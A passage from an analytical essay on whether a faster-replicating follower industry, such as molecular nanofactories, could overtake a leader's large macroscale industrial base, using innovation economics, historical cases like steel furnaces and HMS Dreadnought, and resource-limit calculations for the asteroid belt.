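| 16 days | 213 days | 10,000-fold | 10¹⁶ kg |
| 8 days | 319 days | 10¹²-fold | 10²⁴ kg |

The 16-day leader doubles as fast as Binder's power system does with his light factories, and the 32-day leader doubles as fast as that system does with today's heavier ones. Using these figures as doubling times for the whole industry requires assuming that robots and chips can double as fast, which nobody has shown. The follower's four-day doubling time rests on the same assumption.

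The leader's growth before the crossing depends on the ratio of the doubling times. With $R$ for the initial mass ratio and $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the leader's and follower's doubling times, it is

$$R^{\,T_2/(T_1 - T_2)}.$$

When the leader takes four times as long to double as the follower, the exponent is one-third, and the leader grows 10,000-fold (the cube root of $10^{12}$) before the follower catches up. When the leader takes only twice as long, the exponent is one, and it would have to grow a trillionfold, which would require more material than the asteroid belt contains.

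The follower's advantage could easily be that small if the follower also depends on stored power and long transmission lines. Suppose perfect nanofactories let the follower double every nine days, as in the second row of the earlier table, while the leader takes 16. By the time the leader reached the mass of the whole asteroid belt, in about 17 months, the follower would still be some 40,000 times smaller. To leapfrog an improved leader, a molecular industry must therefore be able to do nearly everything locally as well as build quickly.

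If the follower does achieve a four-day doubling time, improving the leader's macroscale factories so that they double in 16 days instead of a year delays the crossing by only 52 days. But the leader's stock then grows from a billion tons to ten trillion in the seven months before the follower catches up, whereas with the slower factories it would reach only 1.4 billion by the earlier crossing. The larger stock lets the leader occupy far more sites and orbits before it is overtaken.

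## Whether the leader develops or copies the new technology first

A leader with a billion tons of factories can build more laboratories than a newcomer, and has more to lose if the newcomer succeeds. Economists have studied a similar contest between established firms and new entrants since the 1960s. They disagree about which side has the stronger reason to innovate, and many of their assumptions fit a market better than a struggle between states for growth and security.

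### The advantage of more experiments

Suppose each side's chance of a breakthrough in any month is proportional to the number of experiments it runs. A leader that runs nine times as many experiments as the follower will then succeed first nine times out of ten. Even the remaining one-in-ten chance overstates the danger to the leader, because the follower also needs its lead to last. If the leader's chance of success is $a$ per year and the follower's is $b$, the probability that the follower succeeds first and stays alone for at least a time $d$ is

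$$\frac{b}{a+b}\,e^{-ad}.$$

If the leader would take two years on average to make the discovery itself, the follower has a 7.5 per cent chance of getting at least 30 weeks ahead, which was the break-even delay with weekly doubling. It has about a 3 per cent chance of getting at least two and a half years ahead, the break-even delay with monthly doubling. Both delays assume that the leader's old factories can build a bulk seed. Copying by the leader would lower these chances further, but the leader may face more than one follower. Nine followers of this size would together run as many experiments as the leader, and the chance that one of them gets at least 30 weeks ahead would be about 38 per cent.

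These original estimates assume that experiments are interchangeable and that more of them always help. Forethought suggests that industrial size may matter because some kinds of research may not speed up until there is much more physical equipment for running experiments. But in the same research note, Forethought also allows that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before industry has grown much. In that case, the side with the best AI would have the advantage, even if it had fewer factories. Published mechanosynthesis experiments also suggest that the leader may not need the most factories, since the best recent results come from a single company in Ottawa.

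### Bidding to keep a monopoly

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist will often spend more on an invention than a newcomer would, because the monopolist is also paying to keep the newcomer out. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year from a market it has to itself, and an inventor offers to sell the exclusive rights to a slightly better product. The profits would be:

| Who buys the invention | Monopolist's yearly profit | Newcomer's yearly profit |
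|---|---|---|
| The monopolist | 110 | 0 |
| The newcomer | 40 | 30 |

The newcomer would pay up to 30 a year for the rights and the monopolist up to 70, the difference between 110 and 40. The monopolist would win the bidding even if it never used the invention, because its present profit of 100 is still 60 more than it would earn by sharing the market. The monopolist outbids the newcomer whenever the two firms would earn less in total by competing than one monopolist would earn alone.

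Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that their result depends on nobody being able to resell a patent. If firms can trade patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. One firm still ends up with all the production, but either the leader or the newcomer might be the one that sells its patent.

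The argument is much weaker between rival states. No patent would stop a hostile government from building nanofactories, so a leader couldn't protect itself by inventing one and leaving the design unused; it would have to build nanofactories itself. A rival government would also be unlikely to sell a technology that might let it overtake the leader. But a private inventor in a third country might sell, and the leader's greater wealth would then help it buy the technology, just as it helps the monopolist.

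### Protecting old profits

The economist Kenneth Arrow had reached a different conclusion in 1962. *Competition and Innovation* explains that an unthreatened monopolist gains less from a better process than a competitive firm does, because the new profits would replace profits it already earns. If its old business is worth 100 and the new one would be worth 200, the monopolist gains 100 by innovating, while a newcomer would gain the full 200. Economists call this the replacement effect.

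Monopoly does not always weaken the incentive to innovate. *Product Innovation Incentives* describes a model in which a monopolist that can sell both the old product and the new one has more reason to innovate than a firm that would have to compete with the old product, if the new product is of higher quality. According to *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, differences in markets and in the kind of innovation produce "seemingly endless variations" in the theory. Slides published by ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank, give only "probably yes" as the answer to whether courts should presume that monopoly harms innovation.

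Gilbert and Newbery assumed that a monopolist knows exactly what its research will achieve. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) made success uncertain and found that the established firm invests less than its challenger, and so wins the patent less than half the time. It invests less because it still earns money from its old product, and it loses a month of those profits for every month its research brings the invention forward.

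A simplified version shows when this matters. Suppose the winner takes the whole market, worth $V$, and the established firm earns $\pi$ a year until someone succeeds. Its yearly chance of success is $a$, the challenger's is $b$, and the interest rate is $r$. Before research costs, the established firm's position is worth

$$\frac{aV + \pi}{r + a + b}.$$

A little more research raises this value in proportion to $V(r+b) - \pi$. For the challenger, the corresponding quantity is $V(r+a)$. If the two are equally likely to succeed, the established firm's incentive is therefore smaller by the fraction $\pi / [V(r+b)]$. With a new business worth 200, old profits of 5 a year and interest at 5 per cent, the fraction is:

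| Challenger's expected time to success, working alone | How much weaker the established firm's incentive is |
|---|---|
| Never | 50% |
| Five years | 10% |
| One year | 2.4% |

The top row is Arrow's case. The lower rows show that profits from the old technology matter less as the challenger gets closer, because the established firm will soon lose them anyway. A leader is therefore most likely to neglect a new technology when it thinks nobody else is close to developing it.

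### How experience can mislead a whole country

A country can fail to adopt a new technology even when all its firms make sensible decisions. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains this with a model in which Britain and the United States have equal workforces and are equally good at growing food. Factory workers become more productive with experience, and their know-how spreads between firms in the same country but not to the other country. Britain starts with more experience, so it specialises in manufacturing and its lead keeps growing.

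Britain's success also raises its wages. If people everywhere spend a share $\mu$ of their income on manufactured goods, and each country specialises completely, British wages are $\mu/(1-\mu)$ times American ones. If that share is 75 per cent, British wages are three times as high.

Then someone invents a new way to manufacture the same goods. It is better than the old method when workers are equally experienced with both, but nobody has experience with it yet. Suppose a British worker makes ten units a day by the old method and a beginner in either country makes five by the new one. A British firm that switched would double its labour costs per unit. An American firm would get half the British worker's output for a third of the British wage, so its goods would cost a third less than British goods made the old way. American firms adopt the new method, gain experience with it, and overtake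 Britain if the method improves enough.

The general condition for the Americans to start is

$$\frac{A_2(0)}{A_1(K)} > \frac{1-\mu}{\mu},$$

where $A_2(0)$ is a beginner's output with the new method and $A_1(K)$ is British output with the old method after accumulated experience $K$. In the example, a beginner who made fewer than three and a third units a day would be too unproductive even at American wages, and nobody would adopt the method.

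British firms may understand all this and still not switch. Any experience one firm gains will soon spread to the others, so each would rather keep using the cheaper method while another pays for the learning. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could solve the problem by subsidising the new method.

The paper's historical example is the Dutch Republic, which dominated shipping, banking and trade and left cotton spinning to the poorer English. The income figures it cites are consistent with leapfrogging, but they show only that leadership changed hands, not why. Dutch income per head was about 50 per cent above Britain's in 1700 but had fallen below it by 1820, and by 1950 American income was about 50 per cent above Britain's. The paper also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, but Japan's economy grew more slowly than America's for the rest of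 the decade.

According to Brezis and colleagues, leapfrogging requires four conditions, which fit replicators unequally well:

- **A large gap in wages.** Automated factories employ few people or none, so a follower's machines would cost about as much to run as the leader's. In Brezis and Krugman (1993), *Technology and the Life Cycle of Cities*, cheap land also helps new cities to overtake old ones. Unclaimed asteroids might play that part in space, but the leader could use them as well.
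- **A new technology that looks worse at first.** The earliest nanofactories might double more slowly than ordinary factories, and would then be a poor investment for anyone who looked only at the next few years.
- **Old experience that doesn't transfer.** Running mines and smelters probably teaches little about placing molecules.
- **A new technology that ends up much better.** This is the claim that a much faster replicator generation is possible.

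The missing wage gap is a serious problem for the analogy, because cheap labour makes the new method profitable for the Americans while it is still inferior. A leader that acts as one organisation can also pursue both technologies at once. If its stock of factories doubles every year, setting aside a thousandth of it for the new technology would delay its growth by only about half a day. For a leader with a billion tons of factories, that thousandth would be a million tons of equipment.

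The follower's prospects are worse in other trade models. *On the Persistence of Leadership or Leapfrogging in International Trade*, by Motta, Thisse and Cabrales, models two countries that start with products of different quality. The follower can overtake the leader only if the initial gap isn't too wide. Even then, the model also has an outcome in which the leader stays ahead, and the paper shows that a standard test for choosing between the outcomes always selects the one where the leader stays ahead.

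### When the prize is growth and security

A firm may dislike a new product because it takes customers from the old one. A government that wants more industrial capacity doesn't have that problem, since a nanofactory doesn't make a smelter produce less metal. With no old profits to lose, the established side has as strong an incentive as the challenger in the calculation above. Private owners could still lose money if the new machines lowered prices, but the government could pay for the research itself.

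The military stakes make a government that takes the technology seriously even less likely to neglect it. The physicist Mark Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that molecular manufacturing could let a country build and modernise weapons so quickly that rivals would fear falling behind. He expected this to make military confrontation unstable, with each side under strong pressure to act before the other gained an advantage. A leader that accepted his argument would have no reason to delay its research to protect old revenues, but it would have a reason to attack a follower's laboratory rather than compete with it.

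The country that leads in factories might not lead in research. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes could lose the race to human-level AI but win the race to industrial dominance, and whether they might have a structural advantage in expanding physical industry. If they did, a country with weaker AI could own most of the factories, while its rival, despite having little industry, would be a serious threat because it had the better chance of inventing the next generation of replicators.

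Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. At 2.3 per cent annual growth, an economy takes about 30 years to double, which may be where the figure comes from. But an economy that doubles by copying its existing factories doesn't acquire the inventions that normally come with 30 years of growth. It gets more money and equipment for research, and the technological advantage this brings depends on how much extra experiments help.

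### Who has introduced radical innovations

Historical studies of new products have found that established firms do better than stories of their failure suggest. In *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000), Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis traced the origins of 64 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. They counted an innovation as radical if it used a substantially different core technology and gave customers substantially greater benefits than earlier products. An incumbent was a firm that had made and sold the previous generation of the product. Outsiders introduced most of the innovations that appeared before the Second World War, but incumbents introduced most of the later ones.

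There are usually far fewer incumbents than possible entrants, so similar shares of the innovations mean that a typical incumbent was much more likely to innovate than a typical outsider. But a leader in space has to worry about whether any outsider will innovate first, as outsiders did in a substantial minority of the post-war cases. Most of those incumbents also competed in open markets, where they could buy and inspect a rival's product.

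Mitsuru Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) measured the competing incentives in the hard disk industry between 1981 and 1998. Established makers of 5.25-inch drives were slower than entrants to start making 3.5-inch ones. Igami built a model in which each firm looks ahead and weighs its costs, its old sales and its rivals' likely moves, then fitted it to the firms' behaviour. He found that incumbents could innovate more cheaply than entrants and had strong reasons to act before them, but that the fear of losing sales of old drives explained at least 57 per cent of the gap between the two groups.

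This supports Arrow's argument for commercial firms. But it also suggests that a leader seeking growth rather than sales would be much quicker than the drive makers, since it would have their cost advantage without their main reason for delay. However, Igami studied only one industry, and his percentages depend on his model fairly describing how managers decided.

*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2011) examined 36 technologies in seven markets. Technologies that initially performed below the existing standard came from incumbents as often as from entrants, which weakens the idea that leaders overlook them. Those technologies also rarely displaced established firms. None of the three studies includes a technology that could copy itself, so they can't show how long an outsider's lead in replicators would last.

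### Noticing a rival's breakthrough

If the follower succeeds first, the leader must notice the breakthrough, reproduce it and build a seed within the break-even delay. Secrecy can also help a follower before it succeeds, by letting it make progress while the leader has not yet sped up its own research.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues first considered two firms that gain experience at the same rate and can see each other's progress, in a market too small for both to profit from the race. The firm that started first always has the better chance of discovery. The other knows it will have to give up eventually, so it gives up at once to save money, even if it is only a day behind.

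A follower may keep going if research has several stages, because it could get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. It may also keep going if each side learns of the other's progress only after a delay. In one version of the model, firms can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost, without seeing their rival's choice for that period. A follower two steps behind gives up, but a follower one step behind sometimes takes two steps to try to catch up.

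Suppose the patent is worth 100, a slow period costs 4 and a fast one costs 10. If the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the equations imply that the leader takes the slow option about a fifth of the time and the follower takes the fast option about an eighth of the time. Both happen together in about one race in 40, and the firms then have equal chances of getting the patent. A more valuable patent makes both firms work harder and raises the chance of leapfrogging. Halving the delay in information also halves the largest gap that a follower will try to close.

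Surveillance therefore protects the leader by alerting it when to speed up and by discouraging followers from trying. Governments are less likely to be discouraged than firms, which give up when they expect to lose money, because a government that feared domination might continue with only a small chance of success. In the model, the leader also slows down once its rival has dropped out, so good surveillance could delay the new technology.

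How soon the leader could notice a working seed depends partly on how much energy the seed uses. The table assumes a 1 kg seed that doubles weekly and needs 500 MJ per kilogram, as in Phoenix's nanofactory design. The last column applies to a leader whose old factories can make a bulk seed.

| Weeks after the follower's start | Follower's stock | Average power needed to keep growing | Time left before the break-even delay |
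|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 ton | 0.6 MW | 20 weeks |
| 20 | 1,000 tons | 600 MW | 10 weeks |
| 25 | 34,000 tons | 19 GW | 5 weeks |
| 30 | 1 million tons | 600 GW | None |

For the first ten weeks, the follower needs no more power than a small factory and could easily hide on Earth. By week 20, it needs the output of a large power station. In the asteroid belt, it would then give off more than four times as much heat as a dark asteroid one kilometre across absorbs from the Sun. An infrared telescope could detect this heat if someone pointed it at the right asteroid. A leader that waited for such a signal would have ten weeks left. If the stock doubled monthly instead, the follower would reach 1,000 tons after 20 months, and the leader would have ten months left.

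Spies or published papers could give an earlier warning. A laboratory that works with single molecules is much easier to hide than a space programme, but even a lack of published papers can reveal the work. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

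### Copying it in time

If the leader learns that a machine works, it knows the research is worth paying for, but not how to build the machine. Brezis and colleagues argue that much industrial knowledge is hard to write down and passes mainly through personal contact. The leader might therefore need to recruit people from the follower's laboratory as well as steal its drawings. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, even though its spies had supplied detailed information about the American design. Capable AI might shorten this delay, but 30 weeks would still be very little time to reproduce an unfamiliar technology and build a million tons of it.

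If the old factories can't help make the first fabricator, the break-even delay is zero and surveillance alone can't keep the leader ahead. Its best protection would be its own research programme, already close to success, because running the process in many laboratories at once can make up for only a short delay.

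## Whether older factories slow the leader's switch

A leader with a working design for the new machines might still be slow to build them because it owns a huge number of older factories. Suppliers, habits and owners tied to those factories might delay the switch, though the money already spent on the factories is not by itself a reason to wait.

### When to scrap old equipment

The economist W. E. G. Salter set out the usual rule in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). A company should keep an old machine as long as its running cost is below the full cost of a new one, which includes the cost of building it. Suppose an owner is comparing smelters, with these costs per ton of metal:

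| Smelter | Running cost | Cost of building | Full cost from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old smelter that already exists | $60 | Already paid | $60 |
| Another smelter of the old type | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| Smelter of the new type | $30 | $50 | $80 |

The owner should keep the old smelter, since replacing it would raise the cost of its metal from $60 a ton to $80. But any additional smelter should be the new type. If a later design has a full cost below $60, the owner should scrap the old smelter too, however much it originally cost.

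A newcomer would also pay $80 a ton for metal from new smelters. The leader can therefore expand as cheaply as the newcomer, and it has the $60 metal as well.

Old and new factories can run side by side until they compete for something scarce, such as electricity. If old factories double every year and new machines double every week, each megawatt used by old factories increases the stock it supports by about 1.3 per cent a week, compared with 100 per cent for new machines. The leader should then shut down old factories as fast as the new machines can take over their power. It would write off a lot of equipment but gain productive capacity.

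### Why fast growth makes old factories less of a burden

If an industry's stock doubles every $T$ years and nothing wears out, the share of the stock younger than $a$ years is

$$1 - 2^{-a/T}.$$

If an industry doubles every year, half its machines are less than a year old and 97 per cent are less than five years old. In an industry that grows by 3 per cent a year, half the machines would be more than 23 years old. So if the leader's factories can build the new machines in bulk, and the leader stops building the old kind, new machines will make up half its stock within a year, even if they double no faster than the old ones did.

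Fast growth also favours cheap, short-lived equipment, like the solar film in Binder's one-year power system. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that an economy that doubles every year will grow more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. For nearly all those years, the machine will be a negligible part of the total stock of equipment. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a machine that works for 30 years is worth 5.6 times as much as one that does the same work for three. If the owner could instead invest in an industry that doubles every year, the 30-year machine is worth only 14 per cent more than the three-year one (both figures are original calculations). A leader that plans for fast growth would therefore own few factories that it expected to use for decades.

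A leader that copied its factories from modern ones on Earth might have equipment less suited to fast growth. Binder found that the highest growth rate US production methods could support, if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947. Companies had replaced workers with machines, which made each worker more productive but required more capital for each ton of output. With cheap robot labour, some older methods would allow faster growth. Binder estimated that combining them with cheaper equipment, better management and factories without offices or other facilities for people could let the economy double every four to eight months, using technology that exists or once existed. The leader might therefore have good reason to redesign its factories before any rival appeared.

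Freitas and Merkle warn that a macroscale factory might be nearly obsolete after 2 to 20 years of growth. This applies more to the factory's design than to its machinery, because after 20 doublings, half the machinery would date from the last doubling. But the design could be 20 years old if every machine made exact copies of itself. The risk of obsolescence therefore depends on whether the factory can build improved models as it grows. Freitas and Merkle's preferred replicators, which copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds, would finish growing before their design became outdated.

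### Suppliers, habits and owners

**Supply chains and standards.** The leader's suppliers may make the wrong things for the new factories. An industry that makes metal plate, motors and bearings in standard sizes can't immediately supply a nanofactory with very pure molecules. Standards can also last much longer than the machines that first used them. Britain's Great Western Railway laid its first rails about seven feet apart in the 1830s, while most other lines used a narrower gauge. Parliament required the narrower gauge on most new lines in 1846, but the company did not convert its last broad-gauge track until 1892.

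Fast growth doesn't necessarily make the leader's switch easier. If every new machine must fit the existing ones, the amount of equipment to convert doubles along with the industry. The leader can avoid this by giving the new generation its own suppliers and standards, but those suppliers must then start small, as the follower's do.

**Skills and organisation.** In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied companies that made the equipment used to print circuit patterns on silicon chips. Leading companies repeatedly lost their position when a new generation of equipment used familiar parts but connected them differently. For example, engineers at Kasper Instruments examined a rival machine from Canon and decided it was a copy of their own. They missed small changes in how the parts worked together that made it much more accurate. Henderson and Clark argued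 that a company's departments and communication come to match the structure of its product, so its engineers look for problems where the old product had them.

A nanofactory would look nothing like a smelter, so the leader would probably recognize it as a new kind of factory. The leader might more easily overlook a rival's factory that arranged ordinary machines in a new way and doubled much faster. Henderson and Clark's findings therefore apply better to an improved macroscale generation than to molecular manufacturing.

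Owners and workers who depend on the old factories may try to stop the change. Tarr (1980), in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations*, noted that workers who expect to lose their jobs can persuade a government to delay or cancel the modernisation of a steel company it owns. Managers at the state-owned British Steel Corporation told him this had been a severe problem for them. The same pressures could affect a government with no old profits of its own to protect, which weakens the earlier argument that states are free of the replacement effect.

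AI systems that ran the industry would remove some of these obstacles. Each system could copy what the others learned about the new machines, so a leader would not have to retrain millions of people. Binder reports that the best tenth of plants in a typical US manufacturing industry produce at least 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes about a third of the spread between good and bad plants to management, research, information technology and education, which he thinks AI could provide everywhere. But a person or an AI system would still have to run an unfamiliar machine to learn how it behaves. Systems that had spent years optimising smelters could also share the blind spots of Kasper's engineers, unless the leader set up separate teams to work on the alternatives.

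AI would do less to overcome resistance from owners, because people who stood to lose income or influence could oppose the switch as long as humans made the decision. It also couldn't make a rolling mill produce pure chemicals. The physical supply chain is probably the obstacle that would remain in any case.

### How long an economy takes to change what it makes

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long such a physical change could take. Binder models an automated US economy that starts with today's factories, which make too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal for fast growth. A planner chooses at each moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and what new capacity to build, while consumption stays at today's level.

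The planner's final goal hardly affects the result, because over a long enough period the quickest way to get a lot of almost anything is to move to the fastest-growing mix of sectors and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey does best to take the motorway even if it is less direct.

Machinery and metal production double within months, because the economy makes little of either today compared with what fast growth requires. Utilities, mostly electricity, are the slowest-growing essential sector, so Binder uses them as a measure of the whole economy. The last column below is an original calculation from his maximum growth rates.

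| Use of factories | Utilities output doubles | Output reaches 4 times today's | Output reaches 8 times today's | Time for eightfold growth if the mix were right from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Round the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years | 2.9 years |

Starting with the wrong mix therefore delays the economy by about four years with today's working hours, or two years if factories never stop. The delay happens only once, because the economy then grows about as fast as one that started with the right mix. These figures assume that new plant starts work immediately. With realistic construction times, the first doubling takes about four years even if factories run around the clock.

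Taking old assets apart for materials and components would not help much. The US economy has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of them are making things people need, and much of the rest is housing and other property of little use to a factory. Even reusing every component without loss would save the planner a few months at most.

A leader in space would have no shopping centres to convert, and would presumably have the right mix of industry for building more macroscale factories. That mix could still be wrong for molecular manufacturing, but the leader would need to change only enough of its industry to make a seed. In a simpler model, Binder supposed that the old economy funds a separate, fully automated one. If the old economy contributes 13 per cent of its output each year, total output doubles in about five years. If it contributes only 0.1 per cent, total output takes about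 12 years to double. Cutting the contribution 130-fold therefore adds a delay of seven years, or about seven doublings of the automated economy. With a new generation that doubles weekly, the same cut would add about seven weeks.

The greater danger is a delay before the leader can make any seed. If its suppliers took two years to produce the first suitable parts, the leader would far exceed the break-even delay for weekly doubling (30 weeks) and use up most of the break-even delay for monthly doubling (two and a half years).

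### Steel furnaces in America and Japan

Until the 1950s, most large steelworks refined iron in open-hearth furnaces, which took about six hours per batch. The basic oxygen furnace, which blows oxygen into molten iron, took about 45 minutes. Maly (1987), in *Company Size, Age and Innovation Activity in the Steel Industry*, dates its first commercial use to Austria in 1952. The United States had the world's leading steel industry, but Japan switched much faster. According to ASM International, a society for materials engineers, oxygen furnaces made 17 per cent of American steel and 55 per cent of Japanese steel in 1965. By 1970 the shares had risen to 48 and 79 per cent. United States Steel built its first two oxygen furnaces in 1963, 11 years after the process was first used in Austria, when 21 others were already running.

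Critics blamed the managers of the large American steel companies. Adams and Dirlam (1966), in *Big Steel, Invention, and Innovation*, wrote of their "innovative lethargy". New Equipment Digest's *How the U.S. Squandered Its Steel Superiority* criticizes them more specifically for continuing to add open hearths while companies abroad were building oxygen furnaces.

Tarr, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, defended the managers with a version of Salter's rule. He cited a study that found an oxygen furnace saved no more than $1.10 in running costs per ton of steel, while the furnace cost $18 per ton of capacity. Over a 20-year life, that saving would return only about 2 per cent a year, so replacing a modern open hearth made no sense. When scrap metal was cheap, an oxygen furnace could cost over $7 a ton more to run than an open hearth, because it can't use as much scrap. But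 Tarr concluded that nobody should have built a new open hearth after 1956.

To judge how well each country had decided, he divided the growth in its oxygen-furnace output by the growth in its total steel output. A country that kept its old furnaces running and used oxygen furnaces for all its expansion would score 100 per cent.

| Country | Score, 1956–64 | Score, 1964–74 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 132% | 356% |
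| Japan | 61% | 100% |

The United States had the highest score in both periods, and Tarr concluded that other countries had larger shares of oxygen furnaces mainly because their industries were expanding faster. But a slow-growing industry can easily get a high score by replacing old furnaces. If total output rises by 10 million tons and companies also replace 25 million tons of open-hearth output, the score is 350 per cent. A company that built an open hearth by mistake in 1955 and replaced it in 1968 would raise its country's score. Tarr acknowledged that his measure favours countries with a lot of replacement investment. His figures are good evidence against the claim that Americans kept preferring open hearths, but they don't show that American companies switched in time.

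Japan's growth does explain most of its switch. Nakamura and Ohashi (2005), in *Technology Adoption, Learning by Doing, and Productivity*, report that output grew by 15.2 per cent a year from 1957 to 1968, while the share from oxygen furnaces rose from 4 to 83 per cent. If the companies had kept every older furnace running at its 1957 output and used oxygen furnaces for all the growth, the share would have reached 80 per cent. The close match is partly luck, since they also closed open hearths and built electric furnaces. (The 83 per cent is also higher than ASM International's figure for 1970, so the two sources probably cover different plants.)

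Japan also got the technology cheaply. Its government negotiated a single licence for the whole industry for less than half a cent per ton of steel, while the patent holders asked North American companies for 15 to 25 cents or more.

Nakamura and Ohashi found that a plant's productivity fell by more than 14 per cent when it switched furnaces, because workers' experience with open hearths was of little use with the new ones. Even so, the more productive plants were the most likely to switch, usually just after their productivity with the old furnaces had peaked. If a leader's new machines doubled weekly, a similar loss would set the leader back about one day for every week the loss lasted.

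The Soviet Union was slow to switch for other reasons. According to Tarr, it was making steel commercially with a modified oxygen process in 1956, and a Soviet engineer, A. F. Myrtsymov, sat on the United Nations steel committee that advised against building more open hearths. Yet the Soviet plan for 1959 to 1965 assigned 79 per cent of new steelmaking capacity to open hearths. Myrtsymov criticised the plan in a trade journal, and the dispute eventually reached Khrushchev, who supported oxygen furnaces. In the decade after 1964, centrally planned countries averaged 33 per cent on Tarr's measure and the others 100, although his statistics can't separate the effects of central planning from those of state ownership. A leader under a single authority therefore might not switch quickly, even once its engineers knew what to do.

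A leader with self-replicating industry would resemble Japan much more than the United States, since most of its capacity would always be new. But steel companies could switch to oxygen furnaces and keep most of their suppliers and equipment, because an oxygen furnace uses iron from the same blast furnaces as an open hearth and supplies the same rolling mills. Molecular manufacturing would probably require far more new suppliers. It would also offer a much larger reward than $1.10 a ton, and early adopters would get equipment that could build more of itself, which an oxygen furnace couldn't do.

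### HMS Dreadnought

Britain had the world's largest battle fleet when it launched HMS Dreadnought in February 1906. Dreadnought had ten heavy guns and steam turbines that drove it at 21 knots, while most battleships then carried four heavy guns and could reach about 18 knots. It made every older battleship less valuable, and Britain had the most of them. Sir Frederick Richards, a former head of the navy, complained that Britain had in effect scrapped its own fleet.

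Waiting to build Dreadnought might not have protected Britain's old fleet for long, because the United States had already approved two battleships armed mainly with heavy guns, and Japan was planning one. Britain had more shipyards and gun factories than its rivals, and these could build the new type as well as the old. Dreadnought was ready for service in December 1906, only 14 months after construction began, partly because the navy used gun turrets it had ordered for two battleships of the older type.

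Germany's first dreadnought, Nassau, entered service in October 1909. Britain already had about seven, counting battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour. In 1909, fear that Germany was secretly building faster led the British government to order eight more that year instead of the four it had first planned. When war began in August 1914, Britain had about 30 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had fewer than 20. This lead was somewhat narrower than Britain's had been in older battleships, but still comfortable.

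Britain also kept many of its old battleships, as Salter's rule would recommend, and in 1915 it used them to attack the Dardanelles, where it didn't want to risk its newest ships. Germany's Kiel Canal, which linked its Baltic and North Sea ports, was the part of the installed base that caused the most trouble. The larger ships couldn't pass through it, and widening it took until 1914.

The battleship case shows that a leader can make its own equipment obsolete and stay ahead if its factories can build the replacement. It doesn't show that a leader could recover after a rival had moved first. Battleships also don't build battleships, so Germany fell behind only by the number of ships Britain's yards completed during Germany's delay of almost three years. If each side's new fleet had doubled every year from a single ship, the same delay would have left Germany with about an eighth as many ships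 as Britain, and Britain would have been equally far behind if Germany had started first.

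## What is left to gain once resources are claimed

A follower that grows faster than the leader gains little if the leader already owns most of the useful material, sunlight and sites. A shorter doubling time lets the follower claim what is still free more quickly, but it can't increase how much is free when the follower starts.

### Growth under a shared ceiling

Suppose two sides draw on one fixed stock of material, $M$, and each keeps what it takes. The leader holds $L_0$ when the follower starts with a seed $S$. By the time the leader holds $L$, the follower holds $F$, where

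$$\frac{F}{S} = \left(\frac{L}{L_0}\right)^{T_1/T_2},$$

and growth stops when $L + F = M$. The exponent is the number of times the follower doubles for each doubling of the leader. If crowding gradually slows both sides in the same proportion, they take longer to reach the ceiling, but the final shares are the same.

The table applies this to the asteroid belt, using Shubov's estimate of its mass, 3 × 10²¹ kg. The leader doubles every year and the follower starts with 1 kg. These are original calculations, and they ignore travel times and every limit except the supply of material.

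| Follower's doubling time | Follower's final stock if it starts when the leader has 1% | Follower's final stock if it starts when the leader has 90% | Most the leader can have if the follower is still to get half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 97% of the belt | 240 kg | 20% of the belt |
| 1 month | 42% of the belt | 3.5 kg | 0.9% of the belt |
| 6 months | 10 tons | 1.2 kg | 39 million tons |

With weekly doubling, the follower needs about 71 weeks to grow from 1 kg to the mass of the belt. A leader with 1 per cent of the belt would need 6.6 years to take the rest, so the follower has plenty of time. A leader with 90 per cent would need only eight weeks, which is too little time for the follower to catch up.

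A follower that doubles every week ends up with 37 per cent of the belt if it starts when the leader has a quarter of it, but with less than two-millionths if it starts a year later, when the leader has half.

The leader can also look small shortly before it claims the whole belt. If it doubles every year, it has less than 1 per cent of the belt seven years earlier. JordanStone similarly says that building 0.1 per cent of a Dyson swarm is at least 80 per cent of the way to a full one. This fits Shubov's estimate of 50 doublings, since 40 of them come before the swarm reaches 0.1 per cent.

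Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, argue that people rarely recognise this kind of limit until the last three doublings, which take use from an eighth of the stock to all of it. They propose that humanity use no more than an eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material while growth remains exponential. At their assumed growth rate of 3.5 per cent a year, the economy would reach an eighth after 400 years and then have 60 years to stop growing before the material ran out. A leader that doubled every year would have three years. If everyone obeyed the rule, the follower's chance to overtake would end three of the leader's doublings earlier, because there would be less material to compete for.

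### Lunar ground and asteroids

On the Moon, good sites will run out long before rock does. Ground near the poles has more sunlight and some ice, and a leader could occupy the best of it with a small industry. According to Georgia Tech, countries and companies increasingly see lunar sites as prime real estate, and the lack of clear rules could cause an international crisis. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over any part of the Moon, but a working factory on a crater rim still keeps others off that ground. A follower might then have to build nearer the equator, where the long nights would lengthen its doubling time.

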